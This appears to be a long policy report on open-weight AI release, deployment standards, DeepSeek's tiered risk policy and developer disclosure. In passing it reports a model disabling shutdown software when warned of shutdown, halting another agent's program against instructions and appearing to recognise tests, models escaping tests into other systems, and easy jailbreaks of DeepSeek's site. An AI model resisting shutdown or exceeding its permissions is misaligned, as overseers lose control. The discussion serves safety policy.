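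Suppose outsiders gain $10 million for every month that a model's weights are public, and there is a 5% chance that the model has an undiscovered ability that would cause $5 billion of damage. Six months of testing delays $60 million of benefits. If the tests have a 60% chance of finding the problem in time, they avoid expected damage of 0.05 × 0.6 × $5 billion = $150 million, so the delay is worthwhile. If the chance of the dangerous ability is only 1%, the tests avoid $30 million, which is less than the delay costs. The break-even point is 2%. Nobody can currently distinguish a 1% chance from a 5% chance with much confidence, so people who agree on the facts can still disagree about precaution.

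The essay's August 2025 judgment that the best models gave malicious users only negligible advantages is hard to maintain after the hacking results for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. The essay also accepts that governments could, if necessary, require outside tests before a frontier release and a written explanation of the decision. Amodei proposed something close to this a year later, and the remaining disagreement is mostly about what should happen when a model does badly in the tests.

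The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, argues that the greater risk at present is that the government will harm innovation and liberty by favouring one kind of model over another. It says open models let people try ideas that would be too expensive or impossible with a closed one, and that restrictions would weaken American companies against foreign rivals. Its commentary cites a January 2026 study that put open models at more than 90% of closed models' capabilities. This supports the claim that open models are useful, but it also suggests that most users would lose little if only the most capable models stayed closed. The commentary wrongly identifies the AI that attacked Hugging Face as Claude.

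Both pieces object on free speech grounds that weights are information, so a ban on publishing them lets the state decide what people may share and read. AI Frontiers says that some bills in Congress would have made it a crime to upload, or even download, certain open models, and that nobody would accept limits on speech without specific and compelling evidence of harm. The Cato Institute worries that top-down control would let a government interfere with access to information.

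The best answer to the speech objection is that weights also work as a machine. Someone who reads a book about breaking into networks still has to do the work, whereas a capable model can carry out the attack. Governments already control exports of some intrusion software, as the essay acknowledges. Neither piece cites a court ruling on whether the law protects weights as speech. The objection is strongest against punishing people for downloading a model, or against a rule broad enough to cover harmless models. It is weaker against a requirement to test a model before publishing it, though a regulator who could delay publication indefinitely would have much the same power as a censor.

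### If other developers publish anyway

Many defenders of open release also argue that restriction is pointless because somebody else will publish a similar model. Whether they are right depends on what the restriction covers.

A ban on every open-weight model would achieve very little. Criminals would keep the copies they have, and developers in other countries would go on publishing. Amodei similarly argues that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would do little to prevent attacks, because the people planning them are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, adds that an American withdrawal would leave the world using Chinese models, which may have weaker safeguards. He wants the government to promise tens of billions of dollars to developers of open-weight models that meet set criteria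 for performance and safety. But his plan relies on guardrails that users cannot easily remove, and no developer has yet shown that it can make them.

A limit on models above a danger level covers capabilities that nobody has yet published, so it can still prevent or at least delay their release. Suppose four developers can publish such a model, and each is equally likely to do so in any month, taking a year on average. The first release comes after about three months (12/4), or about six if two of them hold back. The extra three months help defenders who can act in that time, but defenders get a full year only if three of the four hold back. This is why Amodei says that testing would need to be global and include China.

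The costs of the two policies also differ.

| What is lost | Ban on every open-weight model | Limit on models above a danger level |
|---|---|---|
| Independent research | All new public weights | Unsupervised study of the most capable models |
| Defence | Future versions of the kind of model Hugging Face used | The strongest local models, unless defenders get special access |
| Lower cost | Most savings, as existing copies become outdated | Savings on the hardest tasks |
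| Privacy and independence | Local use of any new model | Local use of the most capable models |
| Competition | Every open-weight developer | Developers near the limit, who also pay for tests |

Most of the benefits supported by evidence come from models less capable than the best hosted ones. Revolut's engineers and Hugging Face's security team both used such models, and a danger limit set above their level would have affected neither team. A limit low enough to cover GLM-5.2 would have left Hugging Face without the model it needed.

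A fixed limit would cause greater losses over time. As ordinary coding assistants improve, more of them will be able to find and exploit software flaws, so a rule written for a few exceptional models could eventually cover most of the useful ones. Developers could avoid some of that loss by separating the dangerous skill from the rest, as Moonshot tried with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Where they cannot, a regulator would have to raise the limit as defences improve, or accept that open-weight models will fall further behind hosted ones each year.

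## What should a deployment standard require?

A limit on dangerous models is useful only if developers can tell whether a model exceeds it and know what to do if it does. A deployment standard sets in advance the conditions a model must meet before its developer releases it through a given channel. No common standard exists, and Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can publish, with minimal testing, a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

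OpenAI delayed gpt-oss in July 2025 to run more safety tests. Within weeks of its release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability without comparable evaluations, according to Özcan and colleagues. Those models may have been just as safe, but outsiders had to rely on the companies' assurances.

A full standard would require a developer to identify the threats, test the model, compare the results with limits, choose how to release the model, submit that decision to outside review, and monitor for harm after release.

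### Naming the threats and the attackers

A test result means little until the developer says who it assumes will use the model, because it could truthfully report very different risks for the same model depending on the user's budget. Suppose a model has a 0.5% chance of breaking into a certain network each time it tries, and each try costs $50. A teenager with $500 can pay for 10 tries and has about a 5% chance of getting in. A gang with $50,000 can pay for 1,000 tries and will almost certainly get in.

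Zhang proposes describing an attacker by six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Developers would specify these before testing, much as medical researchers register their analysis before a trial. Otherwise, a developer could look at the results first and then choose an attacker whom the model would barely help.

Companies currently set different thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Many of the largest have published a frontier safety framework, which is a plan for testing models for severe dangers and responding to the results. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve of them. In biology, OpenAI's "High" level concerns help to people with a basic relevant technical background. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, considers help to someone with only introductory experience of biology,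 while Microsoft's levels also cover help to people with doctorates. Two companies can therefore both report that a model is below their threshold after ruling out help to different groups of people.

The frameworks also differ on which threats to include. Nearly all cover biological weapons and cyberattacks, but only a few cover manipulation or loss of human control. DeepSeek includes loss of control, while Tse and colleagues leave out both it and systemic risk for lack of evidence that publishing weights makes either worse.

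None of the twelve frameworks in METR's comparison lists the simultaneous failure of many organisations as a separate threat. A developer that follows them will ask whether its model can break into a well-defended network, but may never ask how many other networks have the same weakness. A standard for systemic risk has to require developers to ask both, because the same weakness could expose one company or half the banks in a country.

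### Testing the model that people will run

A standard has to cover the modified versions that other people will make as well as the one the developer releases. Özcan and colleagues report that people have published hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with the refusals deliberately removed. Yet according to METR, only seven of the twelve frameworks include a commitment to bring out a model's full capabilities during testing.

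A tester's instructions to a model can also greatly change the result. Fangcun AI, a safety company in Beijing, ran 34 evaluations of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash model in October 2026. The model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests when warned that a shutdown was imminent, but in only 2% when explicitly told to allow it, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*. A tester who used only the second set of instructions would have found almost no problem. People who run their own copies of a model write their own instructions, so developers should also test with bad instructions.

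Testers also need to examine what a model does while it works on a task. In a long task, the DeepSeek model stopped another AI agent's program to free up memory, although Fangcun had told it not to interfere. A tester who checked only whether the model finished the task would have missed this. Dong Yinpeng, Fangcun's chief scientist, says in Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety* that harm can arise at any stage of an agent's work.

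A model that passes a safety test can still be dangerous. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning whom Zhang quotes, told Canadian legislators that today's tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". If a model fails at all 50 attempts at an attack, its true success rate could still be nearly 6% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval, 1 − 0.05^(1/50)). At that rate, someone who tried 100 times would almost certainly succeed at least once.

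In February 2026, after extensive tests, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. A standard should therefore specify what a developer does when tests are inconclusive. A developer that hosts its model might go ahead and monitor users closely, because it can still withdraw the service, but one considering publishing the model should wait, because it could not undo a mistake.

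### Setting limits before the results arrive

By the time the tests are finished, the developer has paid for the training and may have promised customers a launch date. If it has not set a limit by then, it has a strong incentive to find the results acceptable.

Frontier safety frameworks are meant to prevent this. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company published a framework that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish their own, and four more joined later. Zhang describes the frameworks as if-then commitments, in which a company applies safeguards it chose beforehand if a model crosses a capability threshold.

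OpenAI's framework has two main levels. A model at the High level could significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, and OpenAI promises not to deploy it without adequate safeguards. A model at the Critical level could create a new kind of severe threat, so OpenAI also requires safeguards during development. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows why limits that apply only at release are not enough, since the models that carried it out were still being tested.

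| Commitment | Frameworks that include it, out of 12 (December 2025) |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 |
| Protecting weights from theft | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Stopping deployment if safeguards are inadequate | 9 |
| Stopping development if safeguards are inadequate | 8 |
| Bringing out a model's full capabilities in tests | 7 |

By METR's counts, companies more readily promise to add safeguards than to stop. All twelve frameworks also allow later changes, and some companies have revised theirs since December 2025. Zhang notes that nobody knows whether the commitments would hold under commercial pressure.

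Few companies spell out that the thresholds for stronger security in their frameworks also limit open release. If a company says a model is so capable that it must protect the weights from thieves, it cannot consistently offer the same weights for download unless it can explain why thieves would be more dangerous than anonymous downloaders.

Limits also need to be specific enough that two people would apply them the same way. The European code of practice asks developers to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached, so a developer has its next limit ready before a model gets there. The "yellow lines" that Tse and colleagues take from a companion framework similarly serve as early warnings that a developer should add precautions before a model reaches a red line.

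### DeepSeek's three levels

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a summary of its systemic risk policy in the transparency section of its website. It had already tested models privately for severe risks, according to an unnamed person in the South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says*. In the new policy, the company states what it will do with the results.

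The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control over AI. DeepSeek compares its model with others separately in each area. This matters because a model with a mediocre overall ranking can still be exceptionally good at one dangerous task, as the Brazilian magazine Exame (2026) explains.

The Chinese technology site IT之家 sets out the conditions for each level:

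| Level | Ability in a risk area | What DeepSeek requires |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the best open-weight model | DeepSeek may host the model and publish its weights |
| L2 | Equal to or above the best open-weight model, but below the global frontier | An analysis against the red lines, strict safeguards and explicit approval. Before publishing weights, DeepSeek must also test the model without guardrails and consider a staged release |
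| L3 | Equal to or above the global frontier | An analysis against the red lines. DeepSeek may not publish the weights unless it can show, and record internally, a sufficient safety margin |

The safety margin is the distance between the risk that remains after all precautions and the level of risk DeepSeek considers unacceptable. If the company cannot show a sufficient margin at L3, it may delay the release, substitute another version or limit some of the model's abilities, according to the Russian business site Inc. Russia (2026). An internal ethics committee gives approval at L2.

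DeepSeek decides separately whether to host a model and whether to let people download it. Permission to offer a model through its website, or to other companies' software, does not cover publishing the weights. DeepSeek tests models it is considering for download with the service's protections switched off, which Exame describes as closer to the conditions in which an outsider would run them. An outsider could also retrain the model, so these tests are a minimum.

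The policy is unusually concrete for a company whose popularity rests on downloadable models, but DeepSeek itself draws the red lines, estimates the remaining risk and decides whether the margin is large enough. It acknowledges that its red lines rest mainly on expert judgement and an emerging international discussion (quoted in *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*). According to Delo.ua's *DeepSeek обмежить доступ до своїх найпотужніших моделей ШІ через ризик кібератак* (2026), DeepSeek also calls the rules precautionary commitments until regulation is settled, and intends to revise them as expert opinion and international agreements develop. Exame notes that DeepSeek has not said it will withhold any particular model.

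### One model under DeepSeek's policy

Suppose DeepSeek has a new model that is worse at biology than the best open-weight model and scores below it on the tests for loss of control. The new model is also better than any open-weight model at manipulating people, and equal to the best model in the world at hacking.

The model is at L1 in biology and loss of control, L2 in manipulation and L3 in hacking. The highest level governs publication, because anyone who downloads the weights gets all the model's abilities at once. Averaging the four levels would understate the hacking risk, since being poor at biology doesn't make a model less useful for hacking a bank. DeepSeek must therefore show a sufficient margin in hacking before it publishes the weights. The L2 conditions still apply to manipulation.

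DeepSeek's policy gives no numbers for this, but an example shows how the two channels can lead to different answers. Suppose the company's red line is 50 serious break-ins a year that would not have happened without the model, and it estimates that unrestricted use would cause 60. On the hosted service, filters and account closures would stop two-thirds of these, leaving 20, so DeepSeek can reasonably offer it. Neither safeguard comes with a download, so publishing the weights would lead to all 60 break-ins and cross the red line.

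DeepSeek could remove hacking material from the training data and try again. If the estimate for a download then fell to 45, the model would be 5 below the red line. That margin is too small if the true number could easily be 10 higher than the estimate, but a company that wants to publish may persuade itself that its estimate is more accurate than that.

The levels also change when competitors release new models. The table follows the original version of the hypothetical model, whose weights stay on DeepSeek's servers throughout.

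| Date | Event | Level that governs |
|---|---|---|
| January | DeepSeek finishes the model | L3, because of hacking |
| March | An American company offers a hosted model that is better at hacking | L2 |
| June | A competitor publishes weights that are better at both hacking and manipulation | L1 |

DeepSeek has changed nothing about its model, but by June it may publish the weights without showing any margin. This may be reasonable if hospitals have repaired their software since January. Otherwise, the model is as dangerous to them as it was then, and the only new argument for publication is that criminals can get something worse elsewhere. This moving baseline has its greatest effect at L1, where DeepSeek does not require an analysis against the red lines. A model slightly worse at hacking than GLM-5.3 would qualify for L1 even if it too could turn published patches into working attacks.

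Random variation in test scores can also decide a model's level. If a new model and the best open-weight model are equally capable, the new one has about an even chance of scoring lower on any one test. A developer free to choose among five independent tests then has about a 97% chance (1 − 0.5⁵) of finding at least one on which its model scores lower. DeepSeek could prevent this by naming its tests in advance and assigning the higher level when scores are close.

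The comparison may be impossible at the frontier because DeepSeek cannot readily test a competitor's restricted model, such as Anthropic's Mythos, and has to rely on whatever scores the competitor publishes. DeepSeek's own models will seldom reach L3 if it counts restricted models as part of the frontier, but they will reach it sooner and face the stricter rule more often if it leaves them out.

### Releasing a model in stages

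Özcan and colleagues want developers to release models in tiers instead of choosing between open and closed. Developers would open a model further only when they have credible evidence that they can effectively reduce the risks. The evidence would have to meet a stricter standard at each step, from access for partners to hosted access to downloadable models.

DeepSeek's policy and the frontier safety frameworks contain parts of the tiered approach, but they assign the burden of proof differently. The tiered approach requires the developer to demonstrate safety before widening access. DeepSeek's policy allows both channels by default for a model that trails the best open-weight one. A typical frontier safety framework allows the company to release a model until the model crosses a threshold, and then requires safeguards.

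Hosting a model for a period before publishing its weights gives the developer information that it cannot get from tests. Suppose a fault appears in one conversation in 100,000. A test of 1,000 conversations has only a 1% chance of finding it, whereas a service with a million conversations a day would produce about ten cases daily. The developer could then correct the fault before publishing the weights. Hosting works much less well against deliberate misuse, because a criminal can wait for the download and give the host nothing to observe.

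Staged release also favours large companies. A university group may be able to train a useful model but unable to pay for servers for thousands of users. It could ask a hosting company to run the first stages, but that would add costs and delay. A company that earns money from its hosted model may also keep finding reasons to postpone the last stage.

In *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, proposes a way to deal with such postponement. American AI companies want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats, including the theft and distillation of their models. The institute would give this protection only to companies that promise to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model has passed an independent risk evaluation.

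This would give companies a reason to accept a standard that might otherwise only cost them money. But a fixed schedule would pressure evaluators to finish by a certain date. The institute admits few models may be suitable, since each would have to be good enough to compete with Chinese models and safe enough to publish, without putting the developer's most valuable secrets at risk.

### Verifying customers

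A company that hosts a model can give different customers different abilities. Before unlocking a sensitive one, such as writing attacks to test a client's defences, it can check who the customer is, where they work and why they need it. The public can keep using the ordinary model, which refuses such requests. Zhang gives an example in which a framework might require companies to restrict access to verified users when a model crosses one of the framework's lower thresholds.

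Companies that offer no verified access must either refuse everyone or help everyone. An account approved for security work might have prevented the refusals Hugging Face's investigators met in July.

Verification will admit some people who intend harm and reject some who don't. Suppose 100,000 people apply for access and 100 of them intend harm. If the check catches 90% of the harmful applicants and wrongly rejects 2% of the others, it keeps out 90 attackers and 1,998 honest people, and ten attackers still get in. For an ability that could help someone start a pandemic, rejecting about 22 honest applicants for every attacker may be justified, provided the ten who get in cannot do much. For ordinary security work, the same check may leave more organisations undefended than it protects.

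Verification will probably wrongly reject some kinds of people more often than others. A volunteer who maintains free software, unlike an employee of a large bank, may have no employer to vouch for him. Others will object to giving identity documents to an AI company, or will live in a country the company does not serve. Some attackers will look respectable, as did the group that used Claude for espionage in 2025 by claiming to work for a security company. Criminals can also steal a verified customer's account. A company therefore has to keep monitoring verified customers and limit each account to the abilities its owner needs.

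None of this controls a model that anyone can download. A developer could give the weights only to approved organisations, but it would rely on all of them to keep the file secret. If each has an independent 0.2% chance of leaking it in a year, the chance of at least one leak is about 4% with 20 organisations and 63% with 500. Vetted access to weights can work for a small group of researchers or hosting companies, but the larger the group, the sooner a leak is likely to make the model available to anyone.

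### An outside check on the decision

A developer that sets the limits, runs the tests and interprets the results can make an honest mistake that nobody else is in a position to notice. It also gains from releasing the model. METR reports that all twelve frameworks include some plan for oversight, but oversight can mean anything from an internal committee to an outside body. DeepSeek's ethics committee is internal, and the company's safety margin at L3 only has to be recorded internally.

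Fangcun's evaluation of V4.1 Flash shows how little an outsider can do without the developer's cooperation. DeepSeek gave Fangcun no money, free computing or private access, which protected Fangcun's independence. But Fangcun had to use the same public interface as every other customer, and it finished its tests eight days after the model's release on 17 October. The results could still warn users, but they came too late to influence the decision to release. The Straits Times reports that the model processed about 33.6 trillion tokens through OpenRouter alone in its first week.

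Before an open-weight model is released, an outside evaluator should have early access to it and be able to retrain it, examine the developer's own results and question the choice of attacker. Fangcun warned that the model often seemed to recognise the tests, so an evaluator would also want to know what the developer had seen in ordinary use. The evaluation must also be able to change the outcome, so a developer that ignores an unfavourable report should at least have to explain why.

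Developers can reasonably object that evaluators may leak trade secrets, cause long delays or demand tests of little value. Few organisations have the skills to evaluate these models, and those that do may depend on developers for access or income, which makes them reluctant to deliver bad news. Li Xiaojian, Fangcun's chief executive, expects independent evaluation to become more important as models develop faster, but his company would benefit from that. A standard could reduce these problems by giving evaluators a deadline, having someone other than the developer choose and pay them, and reserving the full check for models near a limit.

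Publishing the weights lets outsiders examine the model without anyone's permission, but by then the developer cannot reverse the release.

### Watching for harm after release

A deployment standard should continue to apply after release, because tests can miss problems. A developer that has published weights has no usage records to search and cannot trace an attack to a particular copy, as Tse and colleagues point out. It can still collect reports from victims and security companies, look for dangerous modified versions, and repeat its tests when someone publishes a better program for running agents. If it finds a serious problem, it can warn users, publish a corrected version and hold back the next model.

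The sites that distribute weights can do some things that developers cannot. Özcan and colleagues include such platforms among the "builders and enablers" who share responsibility for safe release. Hugging Face offers thousands of versions of advanced models from which someone has removed every guardrail. Once one person has stripped the refusals from a model and uploaded the result, others can download it without having to do that work themselves.

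A standard could ask platforms to require test results before accepting a highly capable new model, label versions without guardrails, act on reports of illegal material, and record who uploaded each file. For the most capable models, a platform could also require an account for each download, so it could warn users about a serious flaw. TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, has recommended that developers and open-source communities cooperate more closely on disclosing risks, defining prohibited uses, and clarifying who is responsible for security.

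One objection is that testing all 200,000 text-generation models on Hugging Face in mid-2025 would have cost $100 million, at $500 each. Most are small or old, so a sensible rule would cover only models above a capability threshold and versions derived from them. The platform would still have to recognise renamed versions of those models, and small files that change a model's behaviour without containing the model.

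Removal would also affect people with good reasons to use an unguarded model. Safety researchers study such models to learn how guardrails fail, and defenders may need one that will analyse an attack without refusing. Labels and restricted access would interfere less with their work than removal. But a platform that decides who has a good reason takes on the difficulties of customer verification, and a dominant platform would gain considerable power over which models people can find.

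People can also move the files to a site in another country or share them directly, as they did with Stable Diffusion 1.5 after Runway withdrew it. Platform duties would therefore do little to stop a determined attacker who knows what to look for. But they could make unguarded models harder for everyone else to find, including curious beginners who can now just search for "uncensored".

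## What should developers disclose, and does disclosure reduce risk?

Most of the work that a deployment standard requires happens inside the developer's company, so outsiders learn which tests the developer ran, and whether it acted on the results, only if somebody tells them. A transparency duty is an obligation to tell the public, a regulator or customers about a model, its tests or its incidents. Several laws and codes now impose such duties on some developers. Whether these duties make anyone safer depends on who gets the information and what they can do with it.

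### Kinds of disclosure

When a company publishes a safety policy, such as a frontier safety framework or DeepSeek's three levels, outsiders can compare its promises with what it later does. A company has more reason to keep a promise if it expects someone to notice a breach. This works only if the promise is specific and the text stays available, and DeepSeek's policy reportedly did not remain available. According to Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, OpenAI removed a provision from its framework in April 2025 without including the removal in the document's list of changes.

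A model report, often called a system card or model card, describes what a model can do, how the developer tested it and which safeguards it has. It can show defenders which attacks are about to become easier. If a report in April shows that a hosted model can break into company networks, hospitals have until roughly the autumn to prepare for a downloadable model with the same ability. Other developers also need these reports to estimate marginal risk, because they often cannot test a competitor's restricted model.

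Companies that build products on a model need more practical information, such as the model's known faults, which filters to add, what changed in the latest version and which other models it derives from. A bank that knows how models are related can avoid checking one model's work with a closely related model that makes the same mistakes. A software company can switch off a feature on the day it learns of a fault.

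Authorities need to know how many products depend on each model, since those products could fail together. The developer of a hosted model can at least count its direct customers. Nobody can do this for an open-weight model, because people can run it anywhere. *Beyond DeepSeek*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, names download counts and the number of modified versions as the available substitutes. Neither figure shows whether a copy runs on a student's computer or in a payment system.

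Incident reports describe break-ins, misuse and models' escapes from tests. Of all disclosures, they reduce systemic risk most directly, because they let others correct the same weakness before it harms them. In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all reached other organisations' systems from inside tests. Suppose ten developers make the same mistake in setting up their tests, and each has a 5% chance of an escape in any month. After the first escape, the other nine can expect a combined 0.45 escapes a month until they correct the mistake, which takes them a month once they hear about it. If the first developer tells them immediately, they can expect 0.45 escapes in total. If it waits three months, they can expect 1.8.

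Protected reports by employees cover what managers leave out of other disclosures, such as a test the company cancelled to meet a launch date or an incident it chose not to report. Protection means the company may not dismiss or sue someone for reporting in good faith to a regulator or another suitable body. This protection may also make official disclosures more honest, since managers tempted to omit a bad result know that a colleague could report it. Some employees will be mistaken or hold a grudge, so the recipient needs the skill and legal power to investigate.

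### How much developers publish now

The broadest measurement of disclosure is *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* by Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025). They asked 100 questions about each company and its main model, such as whether the company had published its risk thresholds or a policy on protecting whistleblowers, and gave one point for each satisfactory answer. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed 89.4% of the time.

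The researchers contacted 23 companies. Seven prepared their own reports, half as many as the year before. The researchers compiled reports on six others from public documents, with help from an AI agent whose findings they checked by hand. The remaining ten companies declined or did not reply. Each of the 13 companies with reports could respond to its first score, and this stage raised the average score by almost ten points.

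The final average was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14 each.

| Subject | Questions | Average points | Share of available points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources used to build the model, such as data and computing | 34 | 9.2 | 27% |
| The model, its tests, safeguards and release | 30 | 13.8 | 46% |
| Distribution, use, monitoring and accountability | 36 | 17.8 | 49% |

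The 2024 average was 58, but the two figures are not comparable. Only nine questions stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers made several of the others stricter. They also scored a different group of companies. A few disclosures did disappear. For example, AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) was still reporting these results in October 2026, with a similar caution about the comparison. The index covers the main models the companies had chosen as of May 2025, so it does not show how well they document the much stronger models of late 2026.

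Two disclosure gaps in the index matter for systemic risk. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. A model can score well on questions that were in its training data, so published scores are hard to interpret without this information. Companies also disclosed little about how people use their models or what effects they have, so outsiders cannot work out which services depend on the same model.

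In October 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis published a narrower count, of safety test results from nine Chinese developers. According to *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, a Reuters story in The Indian Express, SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found a published result for 31 of them (3.6%), and only nine (1.1%) had one by the day of release. It found no safety disclosure at all for 813. The other 13 presumably came with statements too vague to count, because SemiAnalysis ignored general claims that a company had tested a model or trained it to be safe.

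The 3.6% depends heavily on how SemiAnalysis counted model variants. According to Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), the 857 releases comprise 741 models meant for products and 116 research models, and SemiAnalysis did not apply a main model's result to other sizes and versions in the same family. A company that thoroughly tests its largest model and publishes it in ten versions therefore scores 10%. If each of the 31 results covered a separate family of ten, the share would be about 36% (310 of 857).

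The rule is strict for good reason, since a smaller or modified version may refuse fewer requests than the one the company tested. But the count gives a tiny model from 2021 the same weight as a frontier model. SemiAnalysis itself warned against ranking the companies by their percentages, because the companies name and number their versions differently.

A more useful finding for systemic risk is that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests for all three of hacking, biological threats and loss of control. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figures for American developers, although OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some major launches. Its count ended before Moonshot, Tencent and Alibaba presented their models with reduced hacking abilities.

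The count also doesn't show how many models the companies tested without publishing the results. DeepSeek, for example, reportedly ran private tests for severe risks before it announced its policy. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* partly explains why companies don't publish such results. Leading Chinese developers generally treat safety as a matter of complying with rules, and Chinese authorities focus on model outputs about sensitive topics, so these developers have little reason to publish a test for biological threats.

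China's official testers publish some results, but seldom in a form that customers can use. In July 2025, CAICT, a research academy under the Chinese government, tested 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai), named the companies, and rated nine of the models as medium risk. But most of the results CAICT reports are anonymous, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Anonymous results can show the industry that a problem is common, but they do not help a hospital choose a model, and they put no pressure on the developer with the worst score.

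### Do companies keep their published promises?

Most of the evidence comes from reviewers who read public documents. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on the dangers of AI, asks a panel of experts to grade leading developers about twice a year. In the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), the panel described a persistent gap between the companies' published frameworks and their actual safety practices.

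In the next edition, in July 2026, the panel found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened earlier commitments, according to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). No company scored above a C+. The seven panellists used public information and companies' answers to a survey. Mistral, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek did not answer the survey, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. These four companies' grades may therefore partly reflect how little they disclose. Mistral, which came last, said the framework did not suit its way of developing models.

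A company can weaken its policy without breaking it. If it raises a danger threshold in March and releases a model in April that the old threshold would have stopped, it has still complied with its policy. Publishing the policies let the panel see that they had changed but did not prevent the changes. Reviewers who work from public documents also cannot tell how often a company follows its own rules day to day.

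The Transparency Index gives a clearer sign that outside pressure changes what companies publish. For the 2024 edition, companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 questions, and some set up internal procedures for preparing their reports. When the researchers asked again a year later, half as many companies took part. These results show only how much companies disclose, and no published study appears to have measured whether AI developers' disclosures reduce harm.

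DeepSeek's technical papers included a figure showing that people could get past its model's refusals up to three times as often as with comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic or OpenAI. The company said a separate "risk control system" had solved the problem. Researchers at the China Media Project then tried the model on DeepSeek's website, where that system was presumably running, and easily obtained instructions for making drugs, poisons and explosives, according to Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?*. Because DeepSeek had published a specific claim, outsiders could check and dispute it. But the model was still available, and anyone who downloaded it got it without the risk control system.

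### Evidence from software, data breaches and aviation

Researchers have measured the effects of disclosure more directly in older fields such as software security. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora and colleagues (2010) studied how quickly software companies fixed flaws reported to them. Public disclosure made a company nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment, but it also meant attackers could read about the flaw before the patch was ready.

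Laws that make companies tell customers about stolen personal data have had a smaller measured effect. American states adopted these laws at different times, so Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti could compare states that had one with states that did not yet. In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011), they estimated that the laws reduced identity theft from data breaches by about 6%.

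Aviation has the best-known system for learning from mistakes that did not end in disaster. Since 1976, pilots and air traffic controllers in the United States have been able to send confidential reports to NASA, which does not regulate them. NASA removes the names and warns the industry about hazards. The regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days. Flying became far safer over the same decades, but aircraft, training and navigation also improved, so nobody can say how much of the gain came from the reports. Reporting is also voluntary, so the number of reports does not show how often each kind of mistake happens.

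Reporting a flaw in a hosted model is like reporting a software vulnerability, because the developer can then correct it for every user. Laboratories can also learn from each other's testing mistakes and near misses, as in aviation. But a report of a dangerous ability in published weights is like a report of a software flaw that can never be patched, so it helps only people who can protect themselves in some other way.

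Readers of a disclosure also need a reason to act on it. People warned about stolen data can change their passwords, and have reason to because they are the ones at risk. A company choosing a coding assistant may read that the model is good at breaking into networks and buy it anyway, since the victims would be strangers. When the harm falls on others, disclosure is likely to work mainly through regulators, insurers and defenders, and only slightly through customers' choices.

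### How disclosure can fail or backfire

Publishing a full account of a dangerous ability can help people misuse it. If a developer publishes the exact prompts that made its model produce a working attack, others can reuse them. A score alone can show criminals which model to choose, as DeepSeek's figure may have done. The usual 90-day delay before a software flaw becomes public gives the maker time to release a patch, but the developer of an open-weight model can't patch other people's copies.

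Developers can limit the danger by giving different audiences different levels of detail. The public might learn that a model can exploit flaws in web browsers, while browser makers and a government testing centre see the method. The public then has to trust those who saw the full details, as it had to after the NSA's warning about encryption in December 2026.

Developers can also choose which results to report. Suppose a developer runs 20 safety tests, the model fails four, and the developer publishes only the other 16. The published results are all true, but readers see a perfect record instead of a 20% failure rate. Publishing the list of planned tests beforehand fixes this, because readers can then notice which results are missing. In the 2025 AI Safety Index, the panel complained that companies' disclosures gave too little attention to some major categories of risk.

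Publishing a model's weights is a poor substitute for documentation, because the weights reveal neither the training data nor the developer's own test results. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the description of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. IBM and AI21 Labs, which both publish weights, averaged 81 in the Transparency Index. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30, below the average for all 13 companies, although they also published the weights of the models that Wan and colleagues scored.

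Missing information about training data matters more now that some developers rely on filtering that data as a safeguard. An outsider with the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro can measure how well it hacks, but cannot confirm what Moonshot removed from the training data or judge whether the filter missed documents in other languages.

A company can describe a danger accurately and still release the model. A transparency duty stops a release only if someone has the power and the will to act on the information. For open weights, that person must also have the information before the weights are published, and SemiAnalysis found results that early for only nine of 857 models.

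### What an independent audit adds

An independent audit checks whether a developer's statements are true and complete. An evaluator tries to find out what the model can do, whereas an auditor also checks whether the company ran the tests it promised, reported bad results as well as good ones, and followed its own policy when deciding to release the model.

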